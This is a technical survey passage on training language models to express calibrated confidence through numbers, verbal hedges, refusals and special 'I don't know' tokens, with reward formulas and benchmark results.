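Qwen remained poorly calibrated after training. Its ECE was still 0.421 on HotpotQA, the dataset it had trained on, so the problem was not limited to unfamiliar questions. It got about 29% of those questions right, which suggests that its average confidence was still around 70%. Yet its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.622 to 0.766, the best of the three models. Qwen had learned to give its wrong answers lower numbers than its right ones, but all the numbers were still far too high. Its 0-to-9 scale can't fully explain this overconfidence, because Ministral used the same scale and did much better.

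The training data also mattered. Training Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA gave a lower ECE on GSM8K (0.075 against 0.128) but a much higher one on HotpotQA (0.231 against 0.041). Training on HotpotQA gave better results on average across all five datasets.

### A reward with the same optimum

Reinforcement learning can use the Brier score too. Guo and colleagues have the model reason, answer and then write a probability p, and give it this reward:

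- 2p − p² if the answer is correct
- −p² if the answer is wrong

The formula comes from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the report:

reward = y − (p − y)² = y − p² + 2py − y² = 2py − p²

The last step works because y is 0 or 1, so y² = y. If the true chance of being right is η, the expected reward for reporting p is 2ηp − p². Its slope, 2η − 2p, is zero at p = η, and the curve bends downward everywhere, so this is the maximum. On average, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 if it reports 30% and loses 0.27 if it reports 90%.

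At the best report, p = η, the expected reward equals η², so the model can earn more by answering more accurately as well as by reporting honestly. Raising its chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the expected reward from 0.09 to 0.36. With the squared error alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0%. With the full reward, doing this earns 0, while a correct answer with a report of 100% earns 1. The incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions, though. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

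For a fixed answer, averaging this reward over all the numbers the model might write gives exactly y minus ConfTuner's loss, the tokenized Brier score. ConfTuner computes that average from the logits, while reinforcement learning estimates it by sampling whole responses. Reinforcement learning can therefore also change how the model reasons and what it answers.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way and report that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 on factual questions, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The first ECE figure looks too low, because standard ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training (0.869 versus 0.345). The figure after training fits the standard formula, so the improvement was probably larger than reported.

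On their other test sets, ECE after training ranged from 0.036 to 0.133. The trained model still erred by being too cautious on an easy dataset and too confident on a hard one. On TriviaQA, it was right 68% of the time, but its average confidence was about 0.48. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, it was right 28% of the time, with an average confidence of about 0.44. Both confidence figures are estimated from the separate averages for right and wrong answers. Within each dataset, the model gave noticeably higher numbers to right answers than to wrong ones.

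Guo and colleagues also compared their reinforcement learning method with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Before any training, 88.5% of wrong answers had a reported confidence above 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to between 7% and 9%, with an ECE of 0.20 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning cut it to 3.2%, with an ECE of 0.036. The methods used different labels as well as different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the Brier score instead of cross-entropy.

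#### When the target is not 0 or 1

Some methods reward closeness to a target computed in advance. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, use a method called CogAlign to train models to write their confidence as a number from 0 to 10. The reward is 1 − 2 × |confidence − target|, plus a bonus of 0.25 for a correct answer. This works because the target is already a fraction, computed from ten sampled answers. It would fail if the target were a 0-or-1 label for whether the answer was correct. If the answer is correct with probability η, the expected distance between a reported confidence p and that label is η + p(1 − 2η). This is linear in p, so the best report is always 0% or 100% (unless η is exactly one half).

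CogAlign then adjusts that fraction according to how scattered the wrong answers are. A question the model never gets right can still have a target of 0.25 if all ten answers make the same mistake. The target deliberately differs from the chance of being correct, and it is never below the share of correct samples. The adjusted target still led to better calibration. On two datasets like those in training, Mistral 7B reached an average ECE of 0.078 with the adjusted target and 0.148 with the unadjusted share. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.075 and 0.102. A rival method that uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper, scored 0.153 and 0.098, about the same as CogAlign with the unadjusted target. The gain seems to come more from the target than from the form of the reward, though it isn't obvious why a target above the measured success rate should improve calibration.

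### Choosing a scale

A scale of 0 to 9 is coarser than one of 0 to 100, but in principle it loses little accuracy. If each digit is read as a fraction of 9, so that 6 means 6/9, the nearest option is always within 0.056 of the true probability, and rounding adds at most about 0.003 to the expected Brier score.

In practice, finer scales have given mixed results. Li and colleagues trained Llama on both scales and found a small advantage for 0 to 100, with an ECE of 0.041 against 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.738 against 0.725. Wang and colleagues also found that finer scales did better on mathematics, the subject of their training data. ECE was 0.141 for integers from 0 to 9, 0.121 for probabilities in steps of 0.05 and 0.086 for steps of 0.01. On general-reasoning datasets outside the training domain, the integers did best, with an ECE of 0.167 against 0.193 for the coarser probabilities and 0.182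 for the finer ones. These last differences may be noise, since the paper gives two different figures, 0.312 and 0.328, for standard reinforcement learning without the extra training stage on the same datasets.

How the model writes the number may matter more than how many options it has. With the same reward, Guo and colleagues got an ECE of 0.133 when the model wrote decimals and 0.234 when it wrote integers. They suggest roughly that a decimal such as 0.7 may be closer to how probabilities appear in ordinary text.

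#### How tokenizers split digits

The tokenized Brier score assumes that every option is a single token. Whether this holds depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer keeps numbers of up to three digits whole, so "7", "81" and "100" are one token each. The tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Ministral split numbers into single digits, which is probably why Li and colleagues used the options 0 to 9 for those two models.

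A scale of 0 to 100 is awkward when the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. If the first token is "1", the number could be 1, 15 or 100. The probability of "81" is the probability of "8" times the probability of "1" given "8", so covering the whole scale takes a separate calculation for each possible first digit. Cross-entropy also doesn't measure how far a report is from the target. If the target is 80, a report of 79 gets both digits wrong, while a report of 89 gets the first digit right despite being much further away.

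Anyone applying a number-based loss to a new model should first run all the options through that model's tokenizer, with the same spaces and punctuation as in the training text.

### Clustering on a few round values

A 101-point confidence scale is of little use if the model uses only a few of the values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked an untrained Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%.

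This leaves few places to set a cut-off. One cut-off rejects 23.6% of answers and gives 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7% accuracy, so a user who wants at least 98% has to use that one.

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose is to average over the digits the model might have written instead of reading only the digits it did write. For a two-digit percentage,

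confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

with d running from 0 to 9 in both sums. Suppose the model would write "95" with a probability of 0.6 and "60" with a probability of 0.4, and it happens to write "95". The tens digits contribute 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78. The units digit contributes 5, because after a "9" the model always writes "5". The result is 83%. The exact average is 81%, since a "6" would have led to a "0", but computing that takes an extra run of the model for each possible tens digit. The formula also needs an exception for 100, which has three digits.

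On the film reviews, averaging produced at least 630 different values, and the program could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. The quality of the reports changed much less, with AUROC going from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE from 0.235 to 0.234 over four classification datasets. Averaging gives a finer scale but doesn't correct overconfidence, and it requires access to token probabilities.

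Averaging over a model's likely answers goes back to Lin and colleagues, who averaged over GPT-3's five most likely tokens when they taught it with examples in the prompt. With 50 examples, GPT-3 came close to the calibration of the fine-tuned version. How much averaging helps a fine-tuned model should depend on the loss. Under cross-entropy with 0-or-1 labels, a model that puts 70% of its probability on 1 and the rest on 0 has an average of 70%, although its most likely token is 1. A model that fully minimized the tokenized Brier score would put all its probability on one number, so averaging would not change its answer.

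#### Why clustering survives training

Training with a calibration reward doesn't necessarily end the clustering. After reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues' Llama model used only seven different confidence values. Wang and colleagues found the same clustering when they trained Qwen3-8B with an algebraically identical reward. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics questions, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

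They trace the problem to the distribution of confidence values before reinforcement learning, which they call the confidence prior. Training can strengthen only the values that the model actually tries. For each value, the push on its logit is

probability of the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose a model can report either 95% or 30% confidence on a question it has a 30% chance of getting right. If both reports are equally likely, the push toward "30%" is about 0.11. If the model writes "30%" only once in a thousand attempts, the push is about 0.0004, or about 250 times smaller, even though "30%" is just as good a report in both cases.

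Sampling is only part of the problem, because ConfTuner's loss covers every number, including those the model never writes, and still has the same gradient with the sign reversed. A model that starts with nearly all its probability on "9" will therefore be slow to change, which might contribute to the weak Qwen result. Under cross-entropy, the push on the target's logit is 1 minus the target's probability, so it is strongest for numbers the model hardly ever writes. This lets cross-entropy bring a rare number into use, but unlike the Brier-type losses, it ignores the distance between numbers.

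This is a reason to use both in turn, as Wang and colleagues do. They first fine-tune with cross-entropy on equal numbers of examples for each confidence target, then apply reinforcement learning. With the reward above, adding the fine-tuning stage lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on general reasoning. The fine-tuning stage improved both measures in both domains for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

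The prior hinders improvement but does not prevent it entirely. Wang and colleagues observed no rise in AUROC during reinforcement learning alone, but their finished model reached 0.824 on their mathematics tests, compared with 0.719 for the original model.

### Reports that ignore the answer

A confidence number can also be uninformative because it depends only on the question, not the answer. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) gave untrained models different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each confidence value. In most cases, the probabilities barely changed from one answer to the next.

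Some of that similarity is justified, because two wrong answers to the same question both deserve low confidence, and the comparison doesn't separate such pairs from pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A second test provides stronger evidence. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, and the untrained models still reported high confidence.

Their training method, also called ADVICE, shows the model a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, both sampled from the model itself. One part of the loss pushes the two confidence distributions apart. Two others act on the average confidence in the correct answer, μ(correct), and in the wrong one, μ(wrong):

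- margin loss = 1 − (μ(correct) − μ(wrong)), or 0 if that is negative
- sum loss = |1 − (μ(correct) + μ(wrong))|

With averages of 0.8 and 0.4, the margin loss is 0.6 and the sum loss is 0.2. Both reach zero only at 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the wrong one. Unlike the tokenized Brier score, then, this loss doesn't make the true probability the best report. Calibration has to come from the model's inability to tell some right answers from wrong ones. (A fourth part of the loss, ordinary language modeling on the correct answer, protects the model's other skills.)

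After this training, confidence dropped sharply when padding replaced the answer, and calibration improved. Seo and colleagues trained the models on TriviaQA and also tested them on MMLU and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. For Gemma 2 9B, ECE on MMLU fell from 0.210 to 0.056, while ConfTuner reached 0.110.

Whether ADVICE or ConfTuner did better depends on the measure. On the two unseen datasets, ADVICE had the lower ECE in five of six model-dataset pairs, but ConfTuner had the higher AUROC in four. The other two AUROC results come from Llama, where the comparison was uneven because Seo and colleagues used the published ConfTuner model, which had been trained on HotpotQA. For Gemma and Mistral, they trained ConfTuner on their own data, and it had the higher AUROC on every dataset, including TriviaQA. Combining the two losses often improved results further. For example, Mistral's ECE on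 MMLU was 0.287 with ADVICE, 0.360 with ConfTuner and 0.218 with both.

Seo and colleagues conclude that a primary cause of overconfidence is that models neglect their answers. Their results show only that training a model to use its answer can improve calibration. This doesn't establish the cause, since ConfTuner also reduces overconfidence without targeting the answer in this way. Models also may not neglect their answers entirely. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, hidden states just after the answer predicted the stated confidence much better than those just before it.

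A model's confidence report can depend on its answer without using information that only the model has. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own reports. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states, so it must have rated the answers using their text and its own knowledge of the subject.

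## Training a model to report confidence in words

Unlike a numeric report, a verbal one requires someone to decide which words stand for which probabilities. The usual method is to write a list of phrases, assign each a range of probabilities, and replace each target number with the phrase whose range contains it. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and "likely" covers 75% to 86%, the training target is "likely". The model then learns the phrase with cross-entropy loss, like any other text.

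### Phrases and their bands

The bands usually come from research on how people read such phrases. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, took theirs from a survey, while *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* used a meta-analysis, which pools many studies. The resulting lists disagree about some common words:

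| Phrase | Band from the survey | Band from the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| "certain" | 100% | 90–100% |
| "likely" | 75–86% | 55–70% |
| "unlikely" | 18–39% | 20–30% |
| "impossible" | 0–1% | 0–10% |

The two lists' probability ranges for "likely" don't overlap. A 60% chance is described as "chances are about even" on the first list and "likely" on the second.

Both papers score a model with the same list it was trained on, so the scores measure calibration under that list. A model that follows the first list perfectly is right about 80% of the time when it says "likely", but it would seem underconfident to a reader who has the second list in mind.

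*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each phrase a Beta distribution (a curve over the range from 0 to 1) instead of a single band. A language model writes sentences containing the phrase, and the curve summarizes ratings of how confident those sentences sound. The curve can therefore be wider for a vague phrase than for a precise one.

### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Chaudhry and colleagues worked with Google's Gemini 1.0 models and built their training data in four steps:

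1. The model answers each question four times and judges whether each answer is true or false. The raw confidence is the normalized probability of "true".
2. Isotonic regression corrects the raw confidence. It fits a staircase that never goes down, using a separate set of questions with known answers. If answers with a raw confidence near 0.9 are right 70% of the time, 0.9 becomes 0.7.
3. The list turns 0.7 into "probably".
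4. The phrase goes before the answer, after it or inside it.

They also capped the number of examples in each band so that the most common confidence levels wouldn't dominate. Removing wrong answers from the training data made no significant difference, although a similar filter ruined Cacioli's run by removing most of the low-confidence examples. Some probably survived the filter here, because an answer that Gemini rates at 10% is still sometimes right.

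For testing, a prompted language model separated each response into an answer and a confidence phrase and graded the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues converted each phrase to the midpoint of its band and computed ECE and the Brier score. The fine-tuned models were well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, the two datasets used for training. The researchers left out a third dataset, TruthfulQA, because the models' true-or-false judgments on it were too unreliable to produce good targets. They also had no numeric version for comparison.

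Phrases placed after the answer gave the lowest calibration error. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that a phrase at the end is easier to learn because it can't influence which answer the model gives.

Later work got the opposite result with a different measure. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* chose confidence phrases based on how often ten sampled answers agreed, then scored how well the phrases matched that agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relation. For Tülu 3 8B, an open model, phrases within the answer scored 0.71 and phrases added at the end scored 0.59. The phrases within the answer often came first, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director".

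The skill carried over to other question sets. After training on PopQA, OLMo2 13B with confidence phrases woven into its answers scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, up from 0.53 on both. These scores measure agreement rather than correctness.

Training with a different list of phrases worked slightly better on PopQA (0.80 against 0.78) when the scorer also used the new list. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 learned arbitrary names about as well as ordered words, and the choice of phrases seems to affect the reader more than the model.

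Some of the learned phrasing for low confidence is odd. On PopQA, where the original model answered only about a quarter of questions correctly, the trained OLMo2 model labeled 34% of its answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". One sampled answer was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A person who wasn't sure would be unlikely to say this, and a reader could easily take it as a denial.

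### What a band hides

Suppose "low", "medium" and "high" each cover a third of the scale. Answers at 67% and 99% then both become "high". Take 100 answers at each level, and suppose that 67 of the first group and 99 of the second are right:

| Report | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% on the first group, 99% on the second | 0 | 0.78 | 0.116 |
| "High" on all 200, read as 83% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.141 |

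Both groups get the same word, so the report no longer ranks one above the other and AUROC falls to chance. ECE doesn't reflect the loss because 166 of the 200 answers are right, which is exactly the 83% that the word stands for. A user who needs 95% accuracy could accept just the second group if the report were numeric, but with words they can only accept all 200 answers or none.

A longer list reduces the problem. Chaudhry and colleagues' list has eight bands, so these two groups would get different phrases, "probably" and "almost certain". Answers at 87% and 99% would still get the same phrases, although an answer at 87% is thirteen times as likely to be wrong. Calibration suffers less, because the middle of a band is never more than 11 percentage points from the true value, and an error of that size adds at most about 0.012 to the expected Brier score.

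### Phrases that shift between datasets

A model that chooses its own confidence phrases might use them consistently, even if it uses them differently from people. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by defining a phrase's confidence as the accuracy of the answers in which the model uses it. On StrategyQA, for example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers, 20 of which were correct, so the phrase's confidence was 65%.

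They prompted seven models, without training them, on seven datasets that included mathematics, medicine and law. They measured each phrase's accuracy on one set of questions and used it as the model's confidence on another. They also asked the models for percentages. These are the ECE scores, averaged over the seven models:

| Source of the confidence value | ECE |
|---|---|
| The phrase's accuracy on the same dataset | 0.082 |
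| The phrase's accuracy on a different dataset | 0.177 |
| The percentage the model writes | 0.166 |

The comparison with percentages gives the phrases an advantage, because Liu and colleagues used graded answers to set the value of each phrase but left the percentages unadjusted. Replacing "90%" with the observed accuracy of answers marked "90%" would probably have improved the numeric reports too.

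The order of the phrases by accuracy also varied between datasets. If a model used its phrases consistently, the order would be similar on each dataset, but the average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. The main analysis included any phrase with at least ten uses, and ten answers give a very rough estimate of accuracy. Raising the minimum to 100 uses left the average at 0.21, so rare phrases probably don't explain the low correlation.

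The accuracy of answers given with a particular confidence phrase mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. If "fairly certain" stood for a fixed probability, a model would use it less often on a harder dataset, and the answers given with it would stay about as accurate. Numerical confidence can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that their model's confidence fell far less than its accuracy on harder questions.

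More accurate models used their confidence phrases more consistently, so today's models may well do better than the ones tested. Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether training on a fixed list would make the phrases more stable.

### Numbers and words side by side

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared the two formats directly in an early experiment in *Alignment for Honesty*. They sampled ten answers from LLaMA2-Chat-13B to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions. If none was correct, the training target was an apology for not being able to answer. Otherwise, the target was a correct answer preceded by a statement of confidence based on the share of correct samples.

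One version gave this share as a percentage, as in "I'm about 90% confident". Another used five phrases, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain". A third version learned the same apologies but did not state how confident it was in its answers.

Most of the results concern refusals. The honesty score in the table averages two percentages: how often the model declines questions it can't answer, and how often it doesn't decline questions it answered correctly before training. A model that never declines scores 50.

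| Test | No stated confidence | Percentages | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (as in training), honesty score | 68.9 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| Non-AmbigQA (unseen factual questions), honesty score | 60.6 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| Non-AmbigQA, accuracy | 47.5% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| Questions about papers too new for the model to know, share declined | 34.2% | 87.3% | 79.9% |
| Easy questions the model could answer, share declined | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

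Neither format was better overall on unseen data. The version with percentages declined more of the questions it couldn't have known the answers to, but the version with phrases declined fewer of the easy ones. The percentage version may simply have been more cautious. The percentages also came with a longer introductory sentence and more possible levels, so the form of the report wasn't the only difference.

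Stating confidence in either format made a much bigger difference than the choice of format. However, Yang and colleagues considered calibration outside the scope of their work and didn't test whether the stated confidence was accurate, so their experiment can't show which format produces better confidence reports.

### "I don't know" as a two-category report

A list can have as few as two entries, in which case the model either answers or says "I don't know". Refusal-aware tuning trains a model to express this choice in ordinary words instead of with an abstain token.

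*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) builds its data by having the model answer every training question once. A question counts as known if the model's answer matches the answer key, and as unknown if it doesn't. In the main variant, every question keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. In another variant, a refusal replaces the answer to each unknown question.

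In the main variant, every answer in the training data is correct, including those marked "unsure", so the phrases reflect only how difficult the question is, as a group average does. At test time, the model has to apply these phrases to its own mistakes.

Labeling a question as known or unknown from a single attempt is also noisy. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, whether it is labeled known depends on chance. Similar questions can then get opposite labels, which *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies as a cause of excessive refusal.

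#### Transfer across domains

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that generalizes to new tasks. To test this, they trained models on half the subjects in two datasets and tested them on the other half. They scored the models by average precision, which is higher when correct answers rank above wrong ones but also rises with accuracy. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons on unseen subjects. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 67.4 to 77.4 on MMLU, while the smallest model fell slightly from 26.1 to 24.8.

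The ranking behind these scores combines the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer, so some of the gain may come from information that a user would never see.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, got less encouraging results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write a refusal in place of its wrong answers. They measured how often the model either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong. This tuning was among the strongest of the eleven existing methods they tried, but the score fell by as much as 33.8% when they trained on one dataset or model and tested on another. On a set of difficult knowledge puzzles, where most of the training examples were refusals, the tuned model declined every question.

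Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they moved from open-ended to multiple-choice questions. Their model with confidence phrases declined 59% of the TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer but only 2.6% of such questions on MMLU. Adding 284 multiple-choice examples to the training data raised the MMLU rate to 14.6%. A lower rate on MMLU may be partly reasonable, since a guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

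Whether a trained model says it doesn't know can depend on the instruction in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts left out this instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

Poor transfer may come more from the training method than from written refusals themselves. *KARL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain, and achieved the best balance between accuracy and abstention on every dataset tested. In the same tests, R-Tuning abstained more than the untrained model but was much less accurate.

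### How people read the words

The main argument for reporting confidence in words is that people already do it. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that phrases are more intuitive than percentages, fit naturally into an answer and work well when a device reads the answer aloud. Words can also explain where the doubt comes from, which a number can't.

Models have also seen these phrases many times in pretraining. But other training data is full of hedges and refusals, and a small part of it can change how a model uses them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, selected 2.5% of the examples in a fine-tuning dataset and rewrote the responses as refusals. All four of their models then abstained more often on unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had the opposite effect.

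The meaning of a phrase also varies from reader to reader. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 hedged statements sounded, from 0 to 100, collecting five ratings for each. They kept only ratings close to the average that their most reliable workers gave for the same level of confidence. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings passed, and only 1,622 statements kept at least three ratings. Careless workers probably caused some of the spread, but probably not all of it.

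The average reading is easier to predict. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings of some statements, and it came within about 7 points of the average rating for the rest. GPT-5 came within about 14 points when they asked it directly.

They used this small model to compare hedges with percentages in models that had no special training. GPT-5 mini's hedges had a lower ECE than its percentages on Natural Questions (0.21 against 0.32) and PopQA (0.23 against 0.33). Its percentages were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.60 on Natural Questions and 0.79 against 0.67 on PopQA. The open model gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern on both datasets, by smaller margins.

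Context can also affect a model's wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A change in wording may therefore reflect the tone of the conversation rather than the model's chance of being right.

One possible solution is to keep the number inside the system and choose the words separately for each reader, which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* suggests as a use for its numeric version. A program could show the same 60% as "likely" to one person and "about even" to another.

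## Training special tokens for uncertainty and abstention

A special token gives a program one fixed signal to look for, so it doesn't have to extract a number from a sentence or decide whether "fairly certain" is certain enough. If the program can read token probabilities, it can also use the special token's probability as a confidence score, even when the model doesn't write the token.

"Special token" can mean different designs. Some developers add a new item to the vocabulary, while others use a fixed string of existing tokens. The token or string can come before, during or after the answer, or replace it.

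### New tokens and fixed strings

A new token needs a row in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the model's input, and a row in the output matrix, which produces the logits. Some models use the same matrix for both. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) points out that in these models, a single new row determines both what the token means as input and how readily the model writes it.

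Developers have to fill that row with something before training starts. Random numbers are the simplest choice, but *Token Distillation* (2025) reports that many studies have found they work worse than the alternatives. A common alternative is the average of all existing rows, which makes the new token's logit the average of the existing logits. Because softmax exponentiates logits, the new token then gets at most an average share of the probability (about 0.00002 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens) and possibly far less, so it can't disrupt the model's output at the start.

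Averaging the whole vocabulary is a problem when adding several tokens, because they all start at the same point. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) finds that later fine-tuning doesn't fully separate them. Another option is to average only the tokens that spell out the new token's name. For example, an abstain token could start from the average of "I", "don't" and "know".

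The starting values of new tokens' embeddings can affect whether training is stable. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding tokens that mark chat turns and reasoning to two language models. Random starting values worked in the smaller model but caused sudden jumps in the gradients and unstable training in the larger one. The developers fixed this by starting each token at the average of the embeddings for the pieces of its name, and by training only the embedding and output layers for the first 100 steps.

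A fixed string avoids these problems. Guo and colleagues' "uncertain" marker is made of tokens already in the model's vocabulary. A model that hasn't been trained to use it will sometimes write it if the prompt explains its purpose, which provides a baseline that a new token lacks. However, the string spans several tokens, so its probability is harder to measure.

### The IDK token

Cohen and colleagues train their abstain token, short for "I don't know", on ordinary web text. They need no questions or answer key, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer. At each position, they compute an uncertainty factor λ:

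λ = Π × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

Π is a cap, which they set to 0.5. They then move a share λ of the training target from the correct token to the IDK token and apply cross-entropy to the mixed target:

loss = −(1 − λ) ln p(correct token) − λ ln p(IDK)

Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and its top choice a probability of 0.5. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target puts 70% of the probability on the correct token and 30% on the IDK token.

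If the correct token is already the most likely one, λ is 0 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on false alarms, −ln(1 − p(IDK)). This penalty is about 0.1 when p(IDK) is 0.1 and about 2.3 when p(IDK) is 0.9.

Despite its name, the uncertainty factor λ measures how far the correct token's probability falls below the top token's. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to a wrong token and 0.001 to the correct one is confident, yet its λ is 0.499, close to the cap. This is useful because confident errors most need correcting.

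With the cap at 0.5, the IDK token never gets more of the target probability than the correct token in any single text. The model can still learn to give the IDK token the highest probability, because it is the same token in every text while the correct token varies. Suppose the model gives its top candidate a probability of 0.1 and each of 90 others 0.01, and these probabilities match how often each candidate is correct. When the top candidate is correct, which happens 10% of the time, λ = 0. Otherwise, λ = 0.45. Averaged over such texts, the IDK token gets 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 of the target probability, the top candidate gets 0.1, and each of the others gets about 0.006.

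#### Precision and recall

Cohen and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral 7B this way on about a billion tokens. These are its results as percentages, along with those of other ways to decide when the original model should abstain:

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, always answers | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
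| Cut-off on the first token's probability | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 58.8 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 68.5 | **52.5** | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| IDK token | **72.5** | 52.0 | **78.1** | 20.5 |

The model answered 72% of questions on TriviaQA and 26% on PopQA (recall divided by precision). On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 48% of all questions to 20%, and the share of right answers stayed the same. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but right answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%. The PopQA trade is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a right one.

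A copy of Mistral trained on the same text with the ordinary loss scored about the same as the original, so the gain didn't come from the extra training text. Measuring agreement among sampled answers worked nearly as well as the IDK token on TriviaQA, but it requires generating several answers to every question.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the test questions as sentences to complete, so that "Where was Michael Jackson born?" became "Michael Jackson was born in". This format matches the training, in which the model continues existing text, but the results don't show whether the model would use the token when a user asks a question directly. On a set of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, average precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8%, while recall fell from 28.2% to 20.8%.

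Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 of the trained Mistral's incorrect outputs by hand. In 16% of them, the model had abstained in ordinary words such as "unknown" or "mystery". This might mean the training carried over to another format, but they don't give the original model's rate for comparison.

#### Two kinds of collapse

Without the cap and the false-alarm penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on the IDK token everywhere. Raising the cap made the model abstain more often when the original model would have been wrong, and slightly more often when it would have been right.

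Even with the cap and the penalty, the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, drifted toward giving every token the same probability. At the worst point, the 160-million model got none of its predictions right, and both models ended well below their original performance.

The cause was the token's starting probability, which was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss contains −λ ln p(IDK), which grows without limit as p(IDK) approaches zero, and the resulting gradients were large enough to damage the rest of the model. In the next larger model (410 million parameters), the token's starting probability was below 0.000000005, but training still worked. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a different initialization would have prevented the collapse, though they didn't test this. In the Laguna case the larger model was the unstable one, so larger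 models aren't necessarily safer.

### Keeping the answer

When a model writes an "I don't know" (IDK) token in place of an answer, the reader can't see the answer, and the model has to decide whether to abstain before writing it out. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares training a model to write the token instead of the answer, before it, or after it. Placing the token after the answer worked best overall. With this placement, the token's probability stayed near zero until the end of the response, so the model decided after writing most of the answer. A developer can also block the token and still get a normal answer.

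Llama 3.2 3B generates five sampled answers to each training question. If all five are wrong, the training example is the correct answer followed by the IDK token. Otherwise, it is just the correct answer. The loss weight for each question rises with the number of correct samples, from 1/6 for none to 1 for all five.

The paper compares this method with R-Tuning, the refusal-aware method of Zhang and colleagues, replacing R-Tuning's phrase with the same token. On the HaluEval questions, the new method put the token on 11.4% of right answers, compared with 50.2% for R-Tuning. Of the answers with the token, 92.1% were wrong under the new method, compared with 80.4% under R-Tuning.

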